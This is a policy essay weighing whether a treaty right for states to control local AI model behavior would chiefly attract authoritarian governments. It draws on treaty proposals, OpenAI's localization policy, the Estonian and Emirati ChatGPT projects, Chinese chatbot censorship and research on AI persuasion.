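# Whether a right to set local AI behavior would mainly draw authoritarian governments into an AI treaty

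## The bargain, the right and the objection to it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build these models, most of them in the United States and China. Several research groups have drafted treaties under which most other states would promise not to build frontier models in exchange for benefits, an arrangement known as a nonproliferation bargain. The best-known precedent is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), whose members without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and kept a claim to peaceful nuclear technology.

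Negotiators could add a behavior-setting right to the treaty's benefits, giving each state a binding entitlement to decide how AI models answer or act within its territory. A government might use this right to make every model on sale work properly in the national language and follow local election law, or to make every model deny a massacre. The possibility of such abuse leads to the objection that the offer would appeal chiefly to governments that want censorship, lend legitimacy to repression, and matter little to democracies.

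No known treaty contains the right, so nobody can look up which governments accepted it. The evidence has to come from related cases, such as AI regulation, what companies already do for governments, and older treaties with similar clauses.

### Why the bargain has to reach almost everyone

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose halting progress toward AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, which they think could cause human extinction. They want every country in the agreement because developers outside it could catch up. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would catch up in perhaps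 a couple of years.

Their draft therefore binds states that have never trained a large model. It bans training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, a count of the arithmetic steps in training). By their figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the ban would cover models well below today's frontier. Other states would accept the ceiling, but only the United States and China would initially have seats on the governing council, each with a veto.

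Many of those states have two reasons to want something in return for signing. The first is the industry they would give up. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Dennis, Manning and colleagues expect some countries to evade an agreement or stay out if they think it would hold back their own AI sector. The second is that a country could come to run its economy and public services on foreign models while having little influence over how they are built, and could struggle to regulate them. The imbalance in computing capacity is already large. An opinion article in The Korea Times, *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), puts the American share of global AI computing capacity at roughly 75 percent, China's at 15 and the European Union's at about 5.

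A state that depends on foreign models can also lose access to them. Another opinion piece, Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, reports that the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, which then had to disable it. A state that has renounced its own program would have good reason to ask for assured access, a guarantee that it can keep using foreign frontier models.

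What states get from a treaty also affects whether they stay in it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects signatories to be more likely to break an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty. He is mainly concerned with the freedom to withdraw, but a government that has lost its say over the AI its citizens use may also feel pressure to break the agreement.

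### What the proposals offer

Dennis and colleagues sort the motives for sharing AI's benefits into three groups. Some advocates want economic growth and development in poorer countries. Some want technological self-determination, a nation's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own values and needs. Others have geopolitical aims, which include winning partners and getting states to accept safety rules. In discussing these geopolitical aims, the paper describes a "Grand Bargain" modeled on Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American program that promoted civilian nuclear technology while trying to contain its military use. Benefits would depend on compliance, so they would be an inducement for states to join an agreement they might otherwise refuse.

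The paper also sorts what a frontier state could share into resources for building AI (chips, data, training, know-how), access to finished systems, and money. It has no separate category for control over how a model behaves, although such control would serve self-determination fairly directly. The paper includes it only indirectly, through cases where a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), because anyone who has the weights can modify the model.

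Providing chips and cash is expensive, and promises to do so are hard to believe. Dennis and colleagues point out that only five of 31 rich donor countries exceeded the United Nations target for foreign aid in 2023, and that a frontier state could later withdraw benefits that recipients had come to rely on. A right to set local AI behavior would cost the state granting it much less money, which may be part of its appeal to negotiators but is also a reason to ask who else it would burden.

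Other proposals offer much the same incentives. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) combines redistribution of economic gains with technology transfer and the non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the treaty proposals published since 2023 and identifies three incentives: a joint international laboratory, shared AI resources, and trade rules that shut uncertified states out of the market. A more recent plan would end production of chips that can train frontier models but allow production of chips that can only run them. Its proponents argue in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that this would let states keep the economic benefits of approved models.

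Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) has the most concrete terms for outsiders, though its author calls it work in progress. Nine founding countries, led by the United States, would build artificial general intelligence together: AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. A non-member would count as "in good standing" if it verifiably had not tried to train a model above 10^27 FLOP without permission and had not attacked members. That ceiling is a thousand times higher than the one Scher and colleagues propose, so the outsider gives up less. It would receive

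- cheap but restricted access to the project's models through a programming interface;
- the ability to trade in AI products;
- a commitment not to use AI to violate its sovereignty;
- a share of the equity, from a pool of 10 percent for all such countries, half of it split equally and half by population.

States not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

The members would keep control of the AI's behavior. Developers describe how they want a model to act in a model specification, and the Forethought plan treats setting its fundamental parts as a major decision. Such a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, which are based on equity, and the agreement of six of the nine founding members. The draft treaty text in the plan's appendix requires only the two-thirds vote. The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity and the other founders 15 percent between them. If all the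 equity carried votes, the founders together would have 67 percent, just enough to decide without the other members.

Non-members get no right to set local AI behavior, because the plan lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership only. Even if non-members' equity carried votes, 180 qualifying countries would each get less than 0.03 percent from the half that the plan splits equally. The sovereignty pledge limits what members do with AI to other countries, but it does not let Indonesia's government, for example, decide what a chatbot tells people in Indonesia.

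The inducements that Scher and colleagues name are security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. An earlier version of their text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, has fifteen articles, none of which deals with local model behavior. It does offer a real inducement by reserving the operation of large, supervised chip clusters for parties to the treaty. But under its article on testing, parties gain no access to models they did not train unless the owner grants it.

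Two papers come closer. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses writing respect for sovereignty into model specifications, so that American AI systems would refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers specifications that several states share, under which models would refuse to break international agreements. In both cases the content is the same for everyone, so each state could not choose its own.

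The published proposals reviewed here offer assured access, money, chips, trade and restraint, but none offers national control over AI behavior. This finding covers a modest number of texts by researchers and advocates, not private negotiations, and new proposals are still appearing. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a long scenario with many policy supplements, was published after the reviews. It sets out a different bargain, in which superintelligence is delayed until 2040 and dozens of companies around the world catch up to the frontier.

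### How developers set a model's behavior

The practical effect of the right would depend on where in a model's production a government could step in. An automated process adjusts a model's billions of weights until the model does well on its training material. Engineers do not write its answers line by line, and nobody can edit an opinion into the finished model by hand. Developers influence its behavior at three points.

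In pre-training, a model learns general patterns from an enormous body of text and other material, which the developer can filter beforehand. If the developer removes most of what people have written about an event, the model will know little about it. Filtering this way for one country means building a separate base model for that country, which is very expensive and requires the kind of large new training run that the treaty drafts restrict.

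The developer then trains the finished base model further, in a stage called post-training. In one common method, people rate sample answers and the training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. This stage shapes the model's manner and most of its habits in refusing requests and handling disputed subjects. A national version needs its own round of post-training, which costs far less than training a new base model.

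A developer can localize a model, or adapt it to one country's language, law, customs or politics, without changing its weights. It can place hidden instructions ahead of each conversation, or run a second program that blocks certain questions and answers. This is the easiest way to localize a model because the developer can switch such rules on for users in one country and off for users next door. Companies already do some of this by choice, and OpenAI has published a policy on it.

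The drafts already leave some of these tools under national control. Scher and colleagues would let anyone carry out training runs below 10^22 FLOP without approval. The usual rule of thumb is six operations per weight per token (a word or piece of a word), so that is enough to train a model with 100 billion weights on about 17 billion tokens. A state that holds the weights of a published model could change its tone, refusals and political line within that limit, without needing a treaty to grant it the right.

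The right would matter for models that somebody else holds. Under the Forethought plan, the founders would encrypt the weights and divide them among themselves, if that proves technically feasible, and outsiders would reach the models only through an interface. An outside government could add its own instructions and filters to services it runs, but it could not order a change in post-training. The chip proposal could narrow the choice further, since one design builds the weights of an approved model permanently into the hardware. Any national version of the model would then have to exist before the chip was made, and only instructions and filters could change afterwards.

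None of these methods is fully reliable. *Demonstrating Restraint* notes that training sometimes fails to produce the behavior a developer intended, and Scher and colleagues observe that users can still word requests to get around a model's restrictions fairly easily. In practice, then, a binding right over behavior would oblige a developer only to make a serious attempt. That attempt would also be hard to check, since *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says current tests cannot establish what a model is inclined to do. Censorship is easier to check, because an official can ask the chatbot about the forbidden subject and read the reply. A government worried about subtle foreign bias has no test that simple.

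### The objection in five premises

Concern about concessions to authoritarian states already appears in this literature. Forethought's comparison of a project led by democracies with one led by the United Nations lists "fewer concessions to authoritarian countries" among the advantages of the democratic project. The same objection can be raised against a right to set local AI behavior.

1. Authoritarian governments value the right more than democratic governments do.
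2. Democratic governments value it little.
3. The states that the right brings into the treaty are therefore mostly authoritarian.
4. This harms the treaty, or the people living under those governments.
5. The grant itself legitimizes repression.

The third premise does not follow from the first two without a claim about the right's added value, meaning what it gives a government beyond what that government can already get by law, pressure or its own models. The third premise is about marginal joiners, the states that join only because a particular inducement is on offer. A dictatorship may value control over chatbots but sign to get chips or security, in which case it would have joined without the right. A government that already blocks foreign models and runs domestic ones it controls might gain little from the right, however much it likes censorship. Without a claim about added value,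 the charge of adverse selection (an offer disproportionately attracting the takers the offerer least wants) is unsupported.

Democracies' dislike of censorship is also not enough to support Premise 2, because the right covers language, law and custom as well. *Sovereign AI* (2025) lists embedding local languages, values and cultural priorities as one of four pillars of sovereign AI, a loose term for national control over some part of AI, with developing economies like India in mind. This shows an interest in the subject, but not that any government would give up frontier AI to secure the right.

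Premise 4 conflicts with the reason for having the treaty. If a halt fails when any capable state stays outside, the treaty needs capable authoritarian states to join as well as democratic ones. A critic who says authoritarian members would harm the treaty needs a further argument, perhaps that they would cheat more, or that voters in democracies would turn against an agreement that accommodates censors. Harm to the people living under those governments is a separate matter, and it depends on how much worse their government would treat them with the right than without it.

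Premise 5 does not depend on who joins, so someone who rejects the first four premises still has to answer it. Legitimation means making a practice accepted as rightful or lawful by people or institutions that would otherwise contest it. A treaty clause could do that even if every government that used the clause would have signed the treaty without it.

### Sorting governments by regime

Testing these premises requires a way to tell authoritarian governments from democratic ones. The usual measure is *Freedom in the World*, an annual survey by the American non-governmental organisation Freedom House. Its analysts give each country up to four points on each of ten questions about political rights and fifteen about civil liberties, and classify it as Free, Partly Free or Not Free. Here, "democratic", "partly free" and "authoritarian" refer to those three groups, except where a study uses another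 measure.

The ratings rest on expert judgment, and different scales can classify countries near a boundary differently. In 2021, for example, Freedom House moved India from Free to Partly Free, while the Varieties of Democracy project, a research program based in Sweden, classed it as an electoral autocracy. Whether Indian interest in local control over AI counts for or against the objection therefore depends partly on which rating one uses. Counting states also gives India the same weight as Tuvalu, despite its far larger population.

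Premise 1 also has a subtler problem, because several of the civil-liberties questions cover free media and free expression, so a government that censors loses points. A finding that Not Free governments censor more therefore partly reflects how the measure is built, and it doesn't show whether those governments would give something up for a treaty right to censor.

The ratings also cover a single year, while some drafts envisage an agreement lasting decades. A state would keep the right when its government changed, so a country that joined as a democracy could still exercise the right when it was no longer one.

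## What a government could control, from language to political line

The harm such a government could do would depend on what the treaty let it control. "A right to set local AI behavior" could mean that Estonia may require chatbots to write good Estonian, or that a monarchy may forbid them to criticize its king, so negotiators offering the right would have to specify which kinds of control it covers.

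### Five kinds of content

A government's demands on a model can concern

1. language and tone, such as handling a small language well, using local forms of address or giving the local emergency number;
2. compliance with existing law, such as the rules on defamation or election advertising that already bind newspapers;
3. the default answer on disputed values, such as whether euthanasia should be legal;
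4. suppression of true information or criticism, for example about a massacre or a minister's finances;
5. insertion of an official line, so that the model praises the government or presents its version of events as fact.

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, deals with several of these in its Model Spec. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) tells its models to set out the considerations on euthanasia without taking a side, but to state clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong. A model asked about Tiananmen Square breaks the rules if it changes the subject, or if it describes the square's parades and monuments but leaves out the killings of 1989. Readers would have trouble recognizing the answer about parades as censorship, because every sentence in it could be true.

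Compliance with law overlaps with the other four kinds because it describes where a rule comes from rather than what it does. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026), an article on the news site Semafor, gives a hypothetical example in which a country prohibits the promotion of LGBTQ content and people who ask ChatGPT about gay rights get a message that their request violates the law. The legislature would have turned a dispute about values into suppression, and the company would only be following the law.

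Values are also hard to separate from facts. When two governments claim the same province, each will call its own map fact and the other's opinion.

### Four choices about how a rule works

The same content can be nearly harmless or quite severe, depending on how the rule operates.

A government could set a default that users can change, or a rule that they can't. OpenAI already ranks its instructions this way. Its root rules hold in every conversation, and below them are system rules that only OpenAI can set. Next come instructions from developers (businesses that build products on the model), then those from users. At the bottom are guidelines, which the model sets aside at any hint that the user wants something else. If a treaty let the Polish government write guidelines for Poland, the government would choose the answer that people get when they haven't asked for a different one. If it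 could write system rules, Polish users could not get a different answer just by asking.

A government could shape an AI's answers with or without users knowing. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model to oppose affirmative action, and the model argues against it to a user who may not know about the instruction. Secrecy matters most when a government promotes an official line, because people discount praise they know somebody ordered. Suppression still works when users are told that something is missing, because they don't learn what it is.

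The rule might cover only the government's own systems, or it might cover the general chatbots that the public uses. A finance ministry whose chatbot defends the budget is doing roughly what its press office does. But people consult general chatbots on many subjects and may take their answers as neutral. Schools and benefit offices fall in between, because the state runs the service but the people who use it often can't go elsewhere.

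Finally, a rule might affect people within the territory or everyone who uses the language. Estonian has about a million speakers, so changing how a model behaves in Estonian affects much the same people as changing how it behaves in Estonia. But Arabic is an official language in more than twenty states. If one Arab government's preferences went into the post-training of a shared model, users in all the others would get them too, and two governments could make incompatible demands. Filters, hidden instructions and separate national versions avoid this problem because they can be limited to one country.

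### OpenAI's limits on localization

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026) allows localization to affect ChatGPT's language or tone but not the substance or balance of facts. If a law requires ChatGPT to omit something, OpenAI promises to tell the user in the same response what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information. It also promises to identify anything added.

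These promises partly conflict, because omitting content from an answer changes its balance of facts. The Model Spec exempts legal compliance from its limits on localization. The exemption covers whatever a country's laws require, so a government could have content suppressed by passing a law, provided OpenAI complied. Users would then see a notice, but the February policy has no provision for a law that forbids the notice.

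The promises about facts and notices also cover only products that OpenAI provides directly to consumers. In the Model Spec, OpenAI encourages developers and administrators of organizations' ChatGPT subscriptions to follow the same principles, but they don't have to if they comply with its usage policies. Some prohibitions apply everywhere, including in deals with governments. OpenAI says it will not allow its models to be used for persecution, mass surveillance, manipulation or eroding participation in civic processes. The policy doesn't specify whether using a chatbot to repeat a government's line counts as manipulation.

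The protection against open refusals is weaker than the protection for facts. Localization may not override any principle above a guideline, but the rule that no topic is off limits is only a guideline. Read literally, this would let OpenAI make a localized ChatGPT decline to discuss a sensitive subject. A stricter reading is possible, since another passage lists refusal to engage with controversial topics as one way a model might improperly steer its user.

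OpenAI has since restated part of the commitment. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), the company promises never to use system messages (hidden instructions it adds) to intentionally compromise objectivity in products like ChatGPT. It also acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the specification. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention no change to localization in the Model Spec updates of December 2025 and August 2026, but both updates included small edits that the notes do not list.

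All of this is company policy, which OpenAI can revise. A binding treaty right would give the decision to governments, and limits like OpenAI's would apply only if negotiators wrote them into the treaty.

### The Estonian and Emirati projects

OpenAI published its localization policy on 6 February 2026, the same day Semafor reported on a version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates. In the policy, OpenAI names only one pilot, in Estonia, and says it is exploring others. Freedom House rates Estonia Free and the Emirates Not Free, so the two projects allow a small comparison of what different governments ask for.

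The Estonian project dates from February 2025, when OpenAI (2025) announced that 10th and 11th graders would get ChatGPT Edu, its education version, by September. By May 2026, OpenAI (2026) counted more than 20,000 students and 4,600 teachers. Thian describes in *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools* how the education ministry, university researchers and OpenAI adapted the app together. The Estonian Language Institute is helping to improve its language and cultural accuracy. The program's head also wants the app to direct students in distress to Estonia's 112 emergency line and local youth services rather than an American number.

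The most noticeable change is that the app asks questions before it gives answers, and students in a survey called it "really annoying". For *AI Leap project lead*, an interview published by Estonia's public broadcaster, ERR, a journalist asked the app for the pseudonyms of the novelist Eduard Vilde, and it asked why he wanted to know. It is hard to call this censorship, even though a government-backed app is, strictly speaking, withholding true information. The app does it to make students think, not to hide something inconvenient about the state, and students can look up the answer elsewhere. A treaty that banned all withholding of true information would therefore ban some ordinary teaching methods.

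Estonia has also limited what the state can do with students' chats. According to Thian, a recent law treats them as private correspondence, which teachers can't read without the student's consent. If a treaty gave governments the right to set how models act, as well as how they answer, a less scrupulous government could order a model to report its users.

Disputed values also came up in Estonia. AI Leap, the foundation that runs the program, commissioned a risk analysis from the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics, which identified twelve potential risks. One is that the app may not be grounded well enough in the Estonian curriculum and culture. Another is "value drift", where an app controlled by a foreign provider might convey values that conflict with the Estonian state's. The analysts do not claim that this has happened, but their concern shows that people in a democracy can want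 influence over values for reasons unrelated to censorship. *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026), an article in the teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht, reports that the program is now expanding to vocational schools.

The evidence from the Emirates is much thinner. OpenAI officials confirmed to Semafor that the company was designing a fine-tuned version of ChatGPT for the country's government. Its partner in the project is G42, chaired by the president's brother. Unnamed people told Semafor that the version would accommodate the local language, political outlook and speech restrictions. One person who had worked on the project said the Emirates hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. That is a single account of what one side wanted while the parties were still working out the details, and OpenAI did not confirm it.

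"Use by the government" could mean a drafting tool for officials or a service the state uses to communicate with residents. An official line matters much more in the second case. Albergotti reports that the global version of ChatGPT would stay available in the Emirates, with notices wherever Emirati law restricts content, so residents would have an alternative.

OpenAI's consumer promises do not clearly cover either the Estonian or the Emirati project. Estonian schools get the app through ChatGPT Edu, which appears to count as an organization's subscription, and a version for a government's own use would probably not be covered either. The Estonian app changes teaching style, while the Emirati one might carry a political line. That difference would come from what each government asks for and what OpenAI privately agrees to, rather than from OpenAI's published rules.

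OpenAI has since expanded its work in the Emirates, which were already the first partner in its OpenAI for Countries program. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes that program as "rooted in democratic values". In November 2026, The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* reported a five-year agreement to spread OpenAI's technology through government, business and education. A separate project turns regulations into a form that AI can read, so that models can help officials check permit applications. Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* reports that the project so far consists of one pilot, on food imports, in which officials keep the final decision. Neither article mentions a political line or limits on speech. Semafor's account therefore remains unconfirmed, though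 business announcements would be unlikely to mention such terms.

### Four rules on the grid

Four familiar kinds of rule show how much depends on the details. Each can take a mild or a severe form.

| Rule | Content | Mild form | Severe form |
|---|---|---|---|
| National school curriculum | Language, tone and values; an official line if the curriculum contains one | A school app follows the syllabus, and students can use other chatbots | Every chatbot in the country must teach the official history |
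| Ban on Holocaust denial | Existing law against a falsehood | The model declines to write denial and names the law | A secret filter also blocks honest questions about the Holocaust |
| Ban on insulting a monarch | Existing law that suppresses criticism | Users in the country see a notice that the law bars an answer | The model silently omits true criticism for everyone who uses the language |
| Praise of a ruling party | Official line | The party runs its own labeled chatbot | A hidden, binding rule makes the public's chatbot praise the party |

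The curriculum is probably the safest of the four for a government to control in Estonia, but a government can also leave facts out of its curriculum. According to OpenAI's own model answer on Tiananmen Square, Chinese history textbooks omit the massacre. A clause entitling each state to have AI follow its curriculum would help Estonian teachers, but it would also extend that omission to chatbots in China.

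Germany criminalizes public denial of the Nazi genocide when it could disturb the peace, and Thailand punishes insults to the king with three to fifteen years in prison. Under OpenAI's consumer policy, both bans would lead to an omission with a notice, but they would have very different effects on what people can learn. Answers that follow the evidence already state that the Holocaust happened, so the German ban would mainly affect requests to write denial material. But a ban on insulting a king can remove true statements about a powerful person.

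These laws also don't divide neatly between democracies and authoritarian governments. Spain, a democracy, has had a criminal law against insulting its king, while the United States, which strongly protects speech, does not criminalize Holocaust denial.

Praise of a ruling party is the easiest case to judge. A party may promote itself under its own name, and such praise in a labeled chatbot is only advertising. But if a government orders the praise and hides the order, users can't tell that they are reading propaganda.

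### Which versions the objection reaches

Any government, repressive or not, might want a chatbot that works in its language and gives the right emergency number. There is little reason to expect that a right limited to language, tone and teaching style would attract mainly authoritarian governments, and it would not legitimize anything that critics of censorship oppose. Letting governments set defaults on disputed values is also fairly safe if users can change them. If users can't, people whose lives the official values condemn lose access to an opposing answer, and the objection about censorship begins to apply, even if a democratic majority chose the rule.

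The objection applies fully when a government can require AI systems to suppress information, or can make the public's chatbot promote an official line without telling users. Telling users reduces the deception but may not answer the charge of complicity. Limiting the rule to government systems reduces the harm more, unless people depend on those systems for schooling or benefits. A rule that affects everyone who uses a language does additional harm because it reaches people in countries whose governments never asked for it.

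Compliance with local law would be the most difficult clause to draft. Any state that can outlaw criticism of its ruler could use the clause to make AI models suppress that criticism, yet the clause sounds modest and many governments would probably ask for it. To prevent this use, negotiators would have to specify what kinds of suppression the treaty doesn't protect. They could, for instance, deny protection to any rule that stops a model from giving true information about public officials, even if national law requires it. Governments that want to censor would then have less reason to join. That would lower the risk of attracting mainly authoritarian governments, but the treaty may need some of them.

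## What authoritarian governments would gain beyond the powers they have

Premise 1 of the objection is that authoritarian governments value the right more than democratic governments do. Several authoritarian governments clearly want to control chatbots' answers, and a few already enforce such control. But wanting this control does not establish the premise, because a treaty gives a government little when it grants a power the government already has.

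### Controls already in force

China's rules are the most elaborate. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023 and require providers to uphold "core socialist values". Providers must also prevent output that incites subversion of state power, damages the national image or undermines national unity, according to *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (Wang, 2026). Training data is also supposed to be true, accurate and objective. The legal scholar Ge Chen takes this to mean that developers must leave out whatever the Communist Party considers politically sensitive, as reported in *China's AI Governance Ambitions and Their Implications for Free Expression* (Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama, 2025).

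The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, must approve most generative models before public release. In July 2024 The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, described the approval tests in a passage quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*. Companies had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to check whether a model gave safe answers. They also had to submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model would refuse, roughly half of them about political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

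The published requirements are milder. A national standard in force since November 2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), bars developers from using a data source if more than 5 percent of its content is "illegal and unhealthy". At least 90 percent of a model's sampled output must be free of 31 listed risks. According to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), the standard requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and it protects ordinary users but gives priority to the regime's political security. A model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to elicit illegal content, but it must answer all others, so Chinese regulators evidently want chatbots to be useful as well as obedient.

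Developers appear to comply. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model gave complete answers to 52 percent of sensitive questions asked in Chinese, and that the figure fell to 30 percent for its R1 model a month later. The models often still contain the information they withhold. The research lab Gazzetta found that DeepSeek's chatbot contained more information about Chinese labor organizing than ChatGPT or Gemini did, but suppressed it more aggressively.

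Just Security's *Human Rights at Risk in the Sprint Toward AI Sovereignty*, which describes that experiment, also covers other governments. Vietnam requires both foreign and domestic chatbots to follow the Communist Party's line on sensitive topics. On paper, it has already given itself the right in its severe form. In June 2025 Russia and Belarus launched a joint plan to develop AI built on "fundamental and traditional values". Both governments also cite such values to justify restricting access to the global internet. Because their plan concerns their own AI, it is evidence of what they want from a model, but not that they want to negotiate over foreign ones.

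Turkey's courts have blocked individual chatbot answers. On 9 July 2025 a court in Ankara blocked some posts by Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X, for insulting the president, the republic's founder and religious values. Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* puts the number at about 50 and reports that xAI was working to remove inappropriate posts. The blocking had begun earlier. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey blocks at least 12 Grok posts on national security grounds* (2026) relays a count of four further cases between February 2025 and August 2026. One concerned a claim that a deputy minister's relative got a civil service job without sitting the required exam, and another concerned alleged stock market manipulation by a different deputy minister. Neither has an obvious connection to national security. A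 court also ordered a block on Grok's entire account in September 2025, but the authorities have not enforced it.

Freedom House rates all five countries Not Free. Because these are cases that journalists and researchers noticed, they show that the demand exists but not how common it is.

### How far a chatbot can move opinion

Beijing fears that chatbots' answers could lead people to question party rule, as Woo (2025) reports in *China is worried AI threatens party rule*. Experiments on persuasion suggest that this fear has some basis and that a government could also use the same influence for its own purposes.

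The largest set of experiments is in Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). They recruited 76,977 British adults and tested 19 models on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements on a 100-point scale before and after talking to a model instructed to argue for one side. A typical conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Compared with a control group that had no such conversation, the leading models moved opinion by roughly 9 to 12 points. For one of them, OpenAI's GPT-4o, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained a month later. GPT-4o was also 41 percent more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message.

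Newer models are also persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 on 6,157 people in November 2025. The overall result matched an earlier round, in which the models were more persuasive than humans.

A national chatbot would mostly answer ordinary questions, though, rather than argue a case for nine minutes, and the evidence that ordinary answers change people's views is more limited. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the positions models express influence users' attitudes, in an experiment that included a model behaving normally. Potter and colleagues (2024) had American voters talk to a chatbot and found that their stated political support shifted by 3.9 percentage points after five turns, according to the summary in *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese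 Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

Persuasion also depends on trust. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with ChatGPT, which argued against a misconception they held, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT was less persuasive to those who had first read a warning that its training data leaned toward the party they opposed. A government therefore has a reason to hide the instructions it gives a chatbot. Perhaps it also has a reason to prefer a foreign company's chatbot to its own, since people who would discount a ministry's chatbot might believe the same message from ChatGPT.

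None of these experiments took place under an authoritarian government, where people used to propaganda may be harder to persuade. Most measured views on policy rather than support for a politician. The experimenters also assigned each participant a chatbot, whereas a government has to get people to use one. The experiments also did not measure the effect of suppression.

A government that wants a persuasive chatbot does not need a frontier model, which makes a treaty look less necessary to a propagandist. Hackenburg and colleagues took Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop, and added a second model that chose the most persuasive of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. Llama's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, matching that of a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. The researchers estimated that ten times more training computation would add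 only 1.6 points.

### What governments can do without a treaty

The most direct powers are legal. A government can fine a provider, block its service or permit only approved models. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, point out that states seldom develop models themselves but can use such rules to control those who do. Companies that want to stay in a market often comply, and xAI's response to the Turkish order suggests that little pressure may be needed.

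Technical control is harder to get from outside. Ball and Hackemann note that filters and hidden instructions require access to the running service, and that post-training requires the weights. The company that develops a closed frontier model has both.

Open-weight models remove that obstacle, and Chinese developers supply many of the best. Wang cites a Chinese newspaper's report that Chinese models accounted for more than half of global token use in February 2026. She also describes a Ugandan chatbot that a developer built by fine-tuning Qwen-3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The chatbot repeats Beijing's preferred account of China and softens criticism of Uganda's own government. The summary doesn't establish that Ugandan officials asked for this, and the softening may have come from the base model. Either way, a government can end up with a deferential chatbot in a local language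 without needing any frontier company's permission.

Governments can influence even foreign models that they have no access to, through the text that developers collect for pre-training. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies of this influence, five of them about China. It first compares the Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models, with about 730,000 news articles that the Chinese state had scripted or distributed through an official app. About 3.1 million documents shared long passages with those articles. They made up 1.64 percent of the Chinese documents and were 41 times as numerous as those from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain leaders and political institutions, the share reached nearly 24 percent.

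Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what commercial models train on, so the researchers looked for traces of the state articles in what the models wrote. They gave several models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of those articles, and the models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases. To test whether such text changes a model's answers, they continued the pre-training of Llama 2, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, on different kinds of Chinese text. After 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favorable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. Unscripted news from state-controlled media, on similar topics and dates, had a weaker effect.

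Waight and colleagues next asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared the answers, which were unlabeled and shown in a single language. In 75.3 percent of pairs, they judged the answer to the question asked in Chinese more favorable to China's government. For questions that weren't about China, they picked that answer about half the time, as expected by chance. The last study covered 37 countries, each home to more than 70 percent of the speakers of its national language. Where the press was less free, models tended to portray the government more favorably in the national language than in English.

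The international result is a correlation, and countries with less press freedom also differ in many other ways. The Llama experiment is better evidence of cause, but it used a small model whose training may differ from that of commercial models. Together, the six studies are good evidence that state media already affect foreign chatbots, and the researchers have since replicated three of them on newer models.

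This influence makes answers friendlier on average, but a censor can't rely on it to make a model avoid a scandal or repeat a slogan. Developers could also weaken it by filtering their data or by extensive fine-tuning. Waight and colleagues expect it to be strongest where a language is rare in the training data and largely confined to one country. Turkmenistan fits that description, but the United Arab Emirates doesn't because it shares Arabic with many other states and their media.

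### What the right would add, state by state

Authoritarian governments cannot use these powers to get a frontier-quality model that also follows the official line. Without a treaty, a government can either admit a foreign frontier model and tolerate some answers it dislikes, or block the model and use a weaker one. A right to set local AI behavior would spare it that choice. Turkey's failure to enforce the order against Grok's whole account may reflect the same dilemma, though there could be other reasons.

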